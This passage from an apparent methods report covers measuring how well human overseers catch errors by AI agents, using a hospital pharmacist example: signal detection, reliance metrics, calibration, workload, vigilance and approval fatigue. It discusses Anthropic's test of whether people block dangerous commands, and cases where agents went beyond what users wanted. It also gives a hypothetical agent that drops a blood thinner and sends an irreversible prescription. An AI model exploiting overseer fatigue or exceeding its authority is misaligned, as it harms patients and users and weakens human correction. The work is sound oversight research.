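Signal detection theory separately measures how well overseers tell faulty cases from sound ones and how readily they reject cases. It assumes each case gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty cases give more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, so the overseer sets a threshold and rejects any case above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for faulty cases and for sound cases, in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

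Gaube and colleagues also treat the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. If a hit means rejecting a faulty case and a false alarm means rejecting a sound one, the formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal distribution that has that proportion below it. Half the distribution lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0, and a tenth lies below −1.28, so z(0.10) = −1.28.

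Without explanations, the experts reject 10 of 20 faulty cases and 8 of 80 sound ones, for a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. This gives d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 and c = −½(0 − 1.28) = 0.64. With explanations, the rates fall to 0.35 and 0.05, which gives d′ = −0.385 − (−1.645) = 1.26 and c = −½(−0.385 − 1.645) ≈ 1.02. The explanations barely change how well the experts tell faulty cases from sound ones (d′), but they make the experts more reluctant to reject (c).

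Readers have to check what each study counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. If a study instead counts rejecting incorrect advice as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, d′ stays the same but the sign of c reverses.

### What the errors cost

A missed error can injure a patient, so it should count for more than a needless rejection, which wastes a pharmacist's time. If a missed error has a weight of 20 and a needless rejection has a weight of 1, the weighted total is 10 × 20 + 8 = 208 for the experts without explanations and 13 × 20 + 4 = 264 for those with explanations. The explanations would reduce the total only if the weight of a missed error were less than about 1.3 times that of a needless rejection.

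These costs also determine where the threshold should be. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule as part of a framework for a commercial test of people's skill at working with AI. If correct decisions earn nothing extra, the rule is:

β* = (share of sound cases ÷ share of faulty cases) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

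Here β* is the smallest likelihood ratio at which the overseer should reject. A ratio of 2 means the evidence is twice as likely to come from a faulty case as from a sound one. In the example, β* = (80 ÷ 20) × (1 ÷ 20) = 0.2, so the experts should reject a case even when the evidence is several times more likely to come from a sound one. The ideal criterion is ln(β*) ÷ d′, or about −1.26 for the experts without explanations, far below their actual 0.64. With the ideal criterion, they would reject about 97% of the faulty cases and 73% of the sound ones, for a total cost of about 70. Rejecting all 100 cases unread would cost 80. At these costs and this error rate, neither group of experts makes the agent worth using.

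In a real hospital, the agent might be wrong only once in 100 cases. The rule then gives β* = 99 × (1 ÷ 20) = 4.95, and the ideal criterion for the same experts is about +1.25. If both groups kept their hit and false-alarm rates from the study, the total cost over 100 cases would be 19.9 without explanations and 18.0 with them. Explanations would therefore reduce the cost, although they increased it in the study. The two groups' costs would be equal at an agent error rate of about 1.6%.

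The hit and false-alarm rates would probably change, though. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rarer. A study with many planted errors can therefore measure sensitivity fairly well, but its cost estimate applies only to its own error rate. Researchers should recalculate the cost for the error rate the hospital expects and check the result against the second study, in which each pharmacist sees a single error.

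### When the formulas break down

The usual formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed for both kinds of case, with equal spread. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes this as the assumption of simple models. The assumption may well be wrong for prescriptions. Some planted errors, such as daily methotrexate, are visible at once and others are hidden in the record, so the evidence probably varies more among faulty cases than among sound ones.

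Unequal spread can make a change in criterion look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the evidence from faulty cases has 1.5 times the spread of the evidence from sound ones. If an expert who starts with the rates in the example becomes more cautious about rejecting, and false alarms fall from 10% to 5%, the expert would catch about 8 of the 20 errors. The calculated d′ would rise from 1.28 to about 1.40 even though the expert was no better at telling the cases apart. The experts with explanations caught only 7, so under this assumption they did slightly worse than expected if only their criterion had changed.

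One remedy is to ask each pharmacist how likely each change is to be faulty, so that researchers can calculate hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds instead of one. Plotting these rates against each other gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination without assuming equal spread. When only accept-or-reject decisions are available, researchers can calculate A′, which *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. In the 100-case example, A′ is 0.81 without explanations and 0.79 with them, which supports the same conclusion as d′. A′ doesn't rely on normal curves, but a single pair of rates still can't show how someone would perform at a different threshold.

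Small samples cause a more practical problem. Each pharmacist sees only eight planted errors, and some will catch all eight. Their hit rate is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total:

Corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (faulty cases + 1)

Corrected false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) ÷ (sound cases + 1)

A pharmacist who catches all eight errors gets a corrected hit rate of 8.5 ÷ 9 = 0.94. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applied the correction only to rates of exactly 0 or 1. Applying it to everyone is better because the same rule then produces every score. The correction removes infinite d′ values but adds no information. Catching seven errors instead of eight still lowers a pharmacist's d′ by about 0.6, a very large drop for one prescription.

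Individual scores based on eight errors are therefore too noisy to rank pharmacists. Even in the 100-case example, if the figures without explanations came from one expert, the 95% interval for a d′ of 1.28 would run from about 0.6 to 1.9. Pooling everyone's decisions before calculating d′ gives more stable rates, but it usually underestimates sensitivity when pharmacists have different criteria.

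The better approach is to analyse all the decisions together in one regression:

z(probability of rejection) = a + b × faulty + e × explanation + f × faulty × explanation

"Faulty" and "explanation" each equal 1 or 0. The coefficient b is d′ without explanations, and f is the change in d′ with explanations. In the example, b is 1.28 and f is −0.02. The model should let the tendency to reject and the ability to spot faults vary between pharmacists, and let difficulty vary between cases. Otherwise it treats 40 decisions by one person as if 40 people had made them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used a related method, grouping 206 decisions by the 27 people who made them.

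### First and final answers

Overreliance rates can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. If a pharmacist approves a wrong dose, the agent may have talked them out of the right answer, or they might have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish these cases by asking for an answer before the person sees the AI's advice and again after.

Suppose a pharmacist writes all 40 prescriptions first and gets 28 right, and the agent gets 32 right:

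| Pharmacist's first answer | Agent's answer | Cases | Used to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 | Neither measure |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Relative AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | Relative self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Neither measure |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the 10 cases in which the pharmacist switches to the agent's right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the 6 cases in which the pharmacist keeps their own right answer:

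RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers followed by right advice

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first answers followed by wrong advice

A pharmacist who takes the agent's answer in 7 of the 10 cases where only the agent was right at first, and keeps their own in 3 of the 6 where only the pharmacist was right, has a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 50%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI first agree, because nobody can tell which of the two the person relied on. This is reasonable for a measure of reliance, but RAIR and RSR therefore omit errors that an overseer and an agent share, which also matter to a hospital.

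Neither number is very informative alone. In the hotel review experiment, people without explanations switched to the AI's answer about 28% of the time when its advice was wrong (an RSR of 71.9%) and 29.6% of the time when it was right. They mostly kept their own answers whatever the AI said, although Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. People with explanations switched about 31% of the time when the advice was wrong and 39% when it was right, which suggests some ability to tell the difference.

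RAIR and RSR can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the example-based explanations look successful.

The main objection to this method is that requiring a first answer changes what people do. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. Radiologists who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when it differed. They also considered the AI less useful, but they took no more time.

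*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found that letting people answer first made them use an AI more. The experiment gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Participants scored 67% if they could answer before consulting ChatGPT, 49% if it was available at once, and 33% without it. Those who could answer first also used about twice as many of the prepared ChatGPT prompts. However, the first answer was optional and the AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether answering first helps people resist bad advice. A pharmacist is more like the radiologists, but we clearly can't assume which direction the effect will go.

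Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so the results apply most directly to workplaces that do the same. In the pharmacist study, this step would also require participants to write all 40 prescriptions themselves, which is ordinary prescribing rather than oversight.

When participants answer only once, after seeing the AI's advice, a group that works alone can supply the missing first answers, as in *Beyond AI advice*. In the gabapentin case, suppose 80% of pharmacists working alone keep the old dose, but only 48% of those who see the agent's change do. The agent changed the minds of an estimated 32% of pharmacists, out of the 80% who would have disagreed with it, so the estimated acceptance rate is 32 ÷ 80 = 40%. Averaging these rates separately over faulty and sound cases gives group estimates similar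 to those from a two-answer study. The estimates can't show what any one pharmacist would have done, and they are unreliable for cases in which nearly everyone already agrees with the agent. *Beyond AI advice* set the rate to zero when everyone working alone agreed with the AI, which lowers the average. Leaving those cases out seems better.

### Comparing people with a rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues object to defining appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and point out that this definition can lead to contradictions. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of these people's errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance.

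Their framework avoids the contradiction by separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which a person takes the AI's answer. To the rational baseline R₀ (always following the person or the AI, whichever is better) and the rational benchmark R (choosing ideally between them in each case), Guo and colleagues add two more scores:

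- The mis-reliant benchmark (Rᵐ) is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but can choose in which cases.
- The behavioural score (B) is what the real person achieves.

Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀), measures the shortfall from following the AI at the wrong rate. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), measures the shortfall from following it in the wrong cases. Both are shares of the possible improvement, R − R₀.

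The 40 prescriptions show the difference. As before, R₀ is 32 and R, for a perfect chooser, is 38. If the two cases that both got wrong contain the same mistake, there are 16 disagreements. Three pharmacists with the same first answers might then handle them as follows:

| | Agent's right answer taken, of 10 | Agent's wrong answer taken, of 6 | Final score (B) | Best score at that reliance level (Rᵐ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
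|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist A | 10 | 6 | 32 | 32 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pharmacist B | 7 | 3 | 32 | 38 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pharmacist C | 9 | 4 | 33 | 35 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Pharmacists A and B get the same score for different reasons. A follows the agent every time and needs to follow it less. B follows it in 10 of the 16 disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker, but not always in the right cases. Telling B to be more sceptical would not help, because B needs a way to tell the agent's good answers from its bad ones, which explanations are supposed to provide.

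Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law school admission questions from the study by Bansal and colleagues and found that people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker using both their judgments and the AI's could barely beat the AI alone. People scored below the AI in every condition, but those who saw an explanation came closer to its score than those who saw only its verdict.

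The benchmark of 38 is an upper limit, because an ideal decision-maker would not know in advance which answer was right. Guo and colleagues obtain a lower limit by grouping similar cases, finding the best choice for each group, and testing those choices on held-out data. With 40 cases, the two limits could be far apart. The framework also lets the ideal decision-maker choose only between the two original answers, so a pharmacist who reconsiders and finds the right dose when both were wrong can do better than the benchmark.

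Guo and colleagues' method also needs a first answer from each person, so the objection to forcing one applies here. Researchers can again use the group working alone to make estimates for a whole group. Instead of counting right answers, they can also use a score that gives dangerous errors more weight, which changes what the ideal decision-maker would do.

### Stated confidence

Accept-or-reject decisions don't show how sure the pharmacist was. A pharmacist who approves a faulty change while thinking it has a 40% chance of being wrong is better calibrated than one who approves it with complete confidence. The researchers therefore ask after each decision how likely the change is to be faulty, from 0% to 100%. A 1-to-7 confidence rating can't measure calibration, because nobody can say how often decisions rated "5" should be right.

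The Brier score is the average squared distance between these probabilities and what was true:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability that a change is faulty, o is 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound, and N is the number of cases. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

A pharmacist who answers 20% for all 40 changes scores 0.16. These answers are perfectly calibrated on average, since 8 of the 40 changes are faulty, but they are useless for deciding which changes to check. Another pharmacist marks 10 changes as suspicious, of which 6 are faulty, and the other 30 as probably fine, of which 2 are faulty. Answering 60% for the suspicious changes and 7% for the rest gives a score of about 0.11. Answering 95% and 1% instead gives about 0.14. The score is worse because of overconfidence, since the pharmacist sorted the changes the same way.

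Researchers should report two parts of the Brier score separately: how closely the pharmacist's stated probabilities match the actual error frequencies, and how well they separate risky changes from safe ones, which corresponds to Lee and See's resolution. Brier scores from studies with different error rates aren't comparable, because a pharmacist who always states the average error rate gets a much lower (better) score when errors are rare.

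The pharmacists' scale should start blank. The sliders that Fogliato and colleagues gave their radiologists started at 0%, so an untouched slider looked the same as certainty that nothing was there. Asking the question after each decision keeps it from influencing that decision, although it may still make pharmacists more careful with the next case.

Good probability estimates don't guarantee good decisions. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People did better when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no. The hospital needs to measure both probability estimates and decisions, because the decisions are what affect patients.

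### What to report

For every group that sees the agent's changes, the pharmacist study should report at least the following:

- how many faulty and how many sound changes the pharmacists rejected, with the totals for each
- d′ and c, with 95% intervals from a model that allows for differences between pharmacists and between cases
- the total cost, using a ratio of costs that the hospital chose before the study, at both the study's error rate and the rate the hospital expects
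- the Brier score and its two parts
- estimates of reliance loss and discrimination loss, using the group working alone to supply the unaided answers.

The researchers should measure RAIR and RSR only if the hospital plans to make pharmacists answer before seeing the AI's answer. A trust questionnaire is optional, but it can help explain why pharmacists behaved as they did. The researchers should name their main outcome before they see any data. If they want to find out whether explanations help pharmacists recognise faulty work, that outcome should be the change in d′. A hospital deciding whether to put explanations on the screen should give more weight to the total cost than to the change in d′.

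## Measuring cognitive load and fatigue

If pharmacists who see explanations miss more errors than those who don't, the explanations may have misled them, or the extra reading may have tired them. Researchers need to know which happened to decide whether to correct the explanations or shorten them. Measures of sensitivity and cost don't distinguish the two causes, so researchers also measure cognitive load and track how performance changes over a session.

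### Ratings, second tasks and recordings

Researchers usually start with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA's Ames Research Center created for aviation. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care* reviewed 25 studies, 13 of which used the NASA-TLX or an adapted version. Right after a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration, usually from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high rating means the person thinks they did badly.

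The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, people also go through all 15 pairs of scales and pick the one in each pair that mattered more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight:

Weighted score = Σ(rating × weight) ÷ 15

Suppose a pharmacist gives these answers:

| | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |
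| Time pressure | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 |

The raw score is 45 and the weighted score is 59, mostly because the raw score counts physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk. The raw score is about as sensitive as the weighted one, according to the digital health review, so it is good enough for comparing groups. The researchers should still report mental demand and time pressure separately.

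NASA-TLX measures how hard the work felt, which depends on how much of it the person did. A pharmacist who approves everything unread will report a light load. The performance scale makes this worse, because someone who unknowingly missed all eight errors will probably report having done well. People also use the scales differently, which adds noise when each group contains different people. Researchers can adjust for this by collecting a baseline rating from everyone after the same practice cases.

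Researchers can also measure load by adding a second task. The pharmacists might press a key whenever they hear a tone, and slower responses would suggest that the prescriptions are taking up more of their attention. This measures load during the work rather than afterwards, but it also adds to the load. As in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulations, the extra task could change how many errors people catch, so it is safer to use the tones with a separate group.

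Logging which parts of the record each pharmacist opens, and for how long, takes little effort and doesn't interrupt anyone. It can also show that an explanation couldn't have helped because the pharmacist never opened it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a few of the expert schedulers never noticed the explanations on their screens. But pharmacists may leave a window open without reading it, and a long look at a lab result can mean either care or confusion. Total time per case is an even worse measure because it includes interruptions and time in the queue.

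Eye tracking shows whether the pharmacist looked at the kidney test, but not whether they understood it. Pupils widen with mental effort but also respond to light, so the screens need the same brightness in every group. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people reading news articles, NASA-TLX scores differed between political and lifestyle articles, but pupil size hardly did. Pupil size may have been too crude a measure, or readers may have rated political articles as harder for reasons other than effort. In the pharmacist study, eye tracking would be more useful for recording what people looked at than for measuring load.

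### Reading load together with errors caught

An explanation can raise or lower cognitive load. If it points to the kidney test behind a dose change, the pharmacist doesn't have to search the whole record. But the pharmacist also has to read it. At 238 words a minute, an average adult reading speed, a 120-word explanation takes about 30 seconds, or 20 minutes over 40 cases.

A lower load is not always good, nor a higher one bad:

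| | More errors caught | No more errors caught, or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Load rises | The explanation prompts useful checking, if people can keep it up for a whole shift | The explanation is clutter |
| Load falls | The explanation guides the search | The explanation may be replacing the check |

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, found higher load along with signs of better oversight. They gave 16 people a side panel to use while an agent worked. The panel listed decisions the agent had made without being told to, suggested ideas and answered questions. Median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale with the panel. People spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without the panel, and six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. Because the researchers planted no errors, nobody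 knows how many unwanted decisions people missed. The panel did several things at once, so the list of decisions may not have caused the extra load, which some participants blamed on suggestions that ran too far ahead of the agent's work.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 24 security analysts and students who sorted real alerts from false ones. With explanations of what would have changed the AI's verdict, participants were right 78% of the time and rated their cognitive load at 58.3. With only a confidence display, they were right 65% of the time and rated their load at 37.5. The confidence display had the lowest load but also the worst accuracy. The study is small, and each person saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence that such explanations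 work.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reported lower cognitive load when clinicians used an interpretable AI tool. Seven junior clinicians gave an average NASA-TLX score of 45.7 with the tool and 51.5 without it. The difference for nine senior clinicians was about as large but could easily be due to chance. The study compared the tool with no AI at all, so the reduction may have come from the AI's predictions or data summaries rather than its explanations.

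### Overload and loss of vigilance

Overseers can miss errors because they have too much to do or because almost nothing happens. A pharmacist with 60 requests an hour may skip the lab results to keep up. One who watches an agent for two hours and sees a single problem has plenty of time but may stop paying attention. Psychologists call this loss of attention over time the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically during the Second World War, among radar operators who detected less the longer they watched.

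Researchers disagree about how soon performance declines. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline Mackworth found was most prominent after 30 minutes of a two-hour task, and that later studies found a decline within five minutes on some tasks. A ten-minute test of live supervision could therefore miss the decline altogether.

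Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes two main camps. Overload theorists think that monitoring is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Underload theorists think that it is so undemanding that people respond automatically and their minds wander. A hospital would give its overseers more breaks if it accepted the overload theory, but might give them more to do if it accepted the underload theory.

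NASA-TLX can't distinguish whether a hospital's overseers have too much work or are losing vigilance, because people may find uneventful monitoring exhausting too. Varying the number of requests and the time on task separately is more informative. If misses rise as soon as the queue grows and fall when it clears, the overseer has too much work. If misses rise with time even though requests are few and the queue is empty, declining vigilance is the more likely problem.

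To look for a decline in performance during the main study, the researchers can put two of the eight planted errors in each quarter of the session and randomise which errors go where. With 25 pharmacists in a group, this gives 50 decisions on faulty changes per quarter. A catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of at least 14 percentage points, so the study could detect only a large decline. The researchers should also count how many sound changes the pharmacists reject in each quarter, to tell whether pharmacists are getting worse at distinguishing faulty changes from sound ones or are approving changes more readily.

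### How many agents one person can check

Suppose the hospital lets its agents work live, and one pharmacist supervises 12 of them. Each agent asks for approval five times an hour, and a careful check takes 90 seconds:

12 agents × 5 requests × 90 seconds = 5,400 seconds = 90 minutes of work per hour

The pharmacist can't check all 60 requests carefully in an hour, however good the explanations are, because that would leave one minute for each, with no breaks. At a careful pace, the pharmacist will get through 40 and leave the other 20 waiting. If the pharmacist approves those 20 unread to keep the agents working, a third of the errors will go unexamined, assuming they are spread evenly across the requests.

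A workload that fills the whole hour with checks is too high. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of people controlling several uncrewed aircraft, cites research in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. For the pharmacist, 70% of an hour is 42 minutes, which is enough time for 28 checks and so for five agents. The 70% limit comes from controlling vehicles, so the hospital should treat it as a starting point for its own tests.

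Cummings and Mitchell start from a formula for the number of vehicles that one person can handle, known as fan-out:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. An agent that needs 90 seconds of the pharmacist's attention every 12 minutes runs alone for 630 seconds, so the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can supervise, is 630 ÷ 90 + 1 = 8. Supervising eight agents would take up the pharmacist's whole hour.

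That figure assumes that the pharmacist turns to each agent the moment it asks. But agents sometimes wait because the pharmacist is dealing with another agent or hasn't noticed the request. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time. If agents wait a minute on average, the fan-out drops to 630 ÷ 150 + 1 = 5.2. In their simulation, where each operator supervised four aircraft, including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay occurred because operators didn't realise that an aircraft needed them.

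Researchers can also use this calculation to choose load conditions. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used the fan-out formula and timings from pilot sessions to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. The pharmacists would have 30, 60 and 90 minutes of work per hour with 4, 8 and 12 agents. The share of faulty requests should be the same in each condition, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

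The researchers can also vary the request rate. Twelve agents that each ask five times an hour send as many requests as four agents that each ask 15 times. The total checking time should be the same, but the pharmacist with 12 agents has to keep track of more patients. If that pharmacist misses more errors, the difference is due to switching between patients.

The researchers can vary trace length by adding routine steps to a trace while leaving the faulty step unchanged. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a coding agent produces about 3,200 words for one task. Reading them all at 238 words a minute would take more than 13 minutes, while a 90-second check leaves time for about 360. The faulty step should appear early in some long traces and late in others, or the study will partly measure how far people read.

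The number of agents a person can keep running is a poor measure of how well they oversee them. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard for supervising several coding agents at once. With it, the developers supervised one more agent at their busiest moment, finished work faster and spent less effort keeping track, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, although that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

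### Approval fatigue

Overseers may also stop reading requests because nearly all the earlier ones were harmless. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons why doctors may override drug alerts. They may have too much to process, or they may have grown used to seeing the same alert. The equivalent in agent oversight is approval fatigue, and reducing the workload won't cure it if the requests remain monotonous.

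*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they had no measure of code quality and couldn't rule out that the agents had improved. The drop in comments may not mean that reviewers read less carefully, because an approval usually needs fewer comments than a rejection.

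Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on the same problem. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the user's permission before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use it in a test environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that decides whether to block an action.

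The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of them blocked, which makes it possible to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

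Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that, in real use, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but careful reviewers could also approve nearly everything. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The rejected plans show that users don't accept everything, though people may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently. Users who approve more also don't always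 supervise less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

The experiment is better evidence than the usage figures because the right answer was known, but the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had little to lose from a deleted file and may have assumed that the test environment was safe. Developers working on their own code might do better, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

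Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't state that it randomly assigned how many requests came before the dangerous one. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who approved fastest from the start.

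Anthropic also doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. If they blocked 3% of safe commands, as users do in practice, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is low but above guessing. The decline could have happened without any loss of sensitivity if the testers became more reluctant to block commands. If d′ stayed at about 0.8, a fall in false alarms from 4.1% to 0.8% would accompany the observed drop in catches from 17% to 5%.

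The company published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and it chose the commands. A clearly dangerous command may be easier for an automated check to spot than a real mistake, which often looks like a sensible next step. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported testing a previous version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic said then that the check was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high. In Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of coding agents, accepted the point about fatigue but noted that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

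A better version of the experiment would randomize in advance whether the dangerous command comes after 5, 25 or 75 requests, and would count the safe commands that people block. It could also show half the participants a one-line reason for each command. Anthropic's experiment didn't compare requests with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations slow the decline or whether people stop reading them too.

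## Recording and judging interventions

Suppose two pharmacists each supervise agents for an afternoon, and each intervenes three times. The first pharmacist's agents make three errors, and the pharmacist stops them all. The second pharmacist's agents make eight errors, but the pharmacist stops only one and twice halts work that was sound. Counting only interventions would rate the two pharmacists equally.

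A low count of interventions is ambiguous too, because the agent may be performing well or the user may not be watching. Before building their side panel, Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents regularly. Ten often watched the agent for errors, but 11 also switched to other work while it ran, and seven turned to their phones or social media. One participant, who said "I basically trust it," had no technical background and couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing.

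A count of interventions is more informative alongside a measure of results. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's research, reports that interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better agents could plausibly explain both changes, but the figures don't measure how many errors the staff missed in August or December.

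### What to record about each event

Imagine that the hospital follows its main study with a test of live supervision, in which a pharmacist watches the agent work on one patient at a time. One session goes like this:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The agent drops the patient's blood thinner because of a note written before surgery, and overlooks the later note to restart it |
| 9 | The agent sends the prescription to an outside pharmacy, and the system has no way to recall it |
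| 11 | The pharmacist notices the missing drug and stops the agent |

For each event, the researchers fill in six fields:

| Field | Codes | The blood thinner case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Output, trace, explanation, patient record, alert or routine check | The drug was missing from the output |
| Type | Question, correction, redirection, pause, stop or takeover | Stop |
| Needed | Yes; no, but a reasonable check; no | Yes |
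| Timing | Before the irreversible step, after it, or never | Two minutes after it |
| Result | Fixed, partly fixed, not fixed or made worse | Partly fixed, because the prescription had already gone out |
| Cost | The overseer's time, lost work and delay to the patient | Six minutes, including a call to the outside pharmacy |

The pharmacist can correct the agent by pointing out a fault and asking for a fix, or redirect it by changing the approach or the task. The pharmacist can also pause the run so that it can resume later, stop it permanently, or take over the work. A question counts as an intervention only if it changes what the agent does, for instance by making it recheck a result. The researchers should also log other questions, since they may show when the pharmacist first became suspicious.

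Sorting interventions into types requires written rules. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, has usable rules for deciding whether a message pushes back on the agent's work. A message does not count as pushback if it gives the next instruction, answers the agent's question or adds information the agent could not have had. The people labeling messages have to consider what the agent had just done and not rely on the person's tone alone.

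Small differences in the rules for what counts as pushback change the count. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions, counts supplying missing context as a correction and treats "why did you use a list here?" as an ordinary question. Under the rules in *SWE-WhatIf*, supplying the context might not count, and the question would count if it expressed doubt about the agent's choice. Comparing rates of pushback between studies therefore requires comparing their rules first.

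When a pharmacist should have intervened but didn't, the log has no entry for it. The researchers therefore fill in one row for every planted error, whether or not the pharmacist acted, and then add rows for interventions at other times. For each missed error, they also record what was on the screen and what the pharmacist was doing.

### Faults behind a correct result

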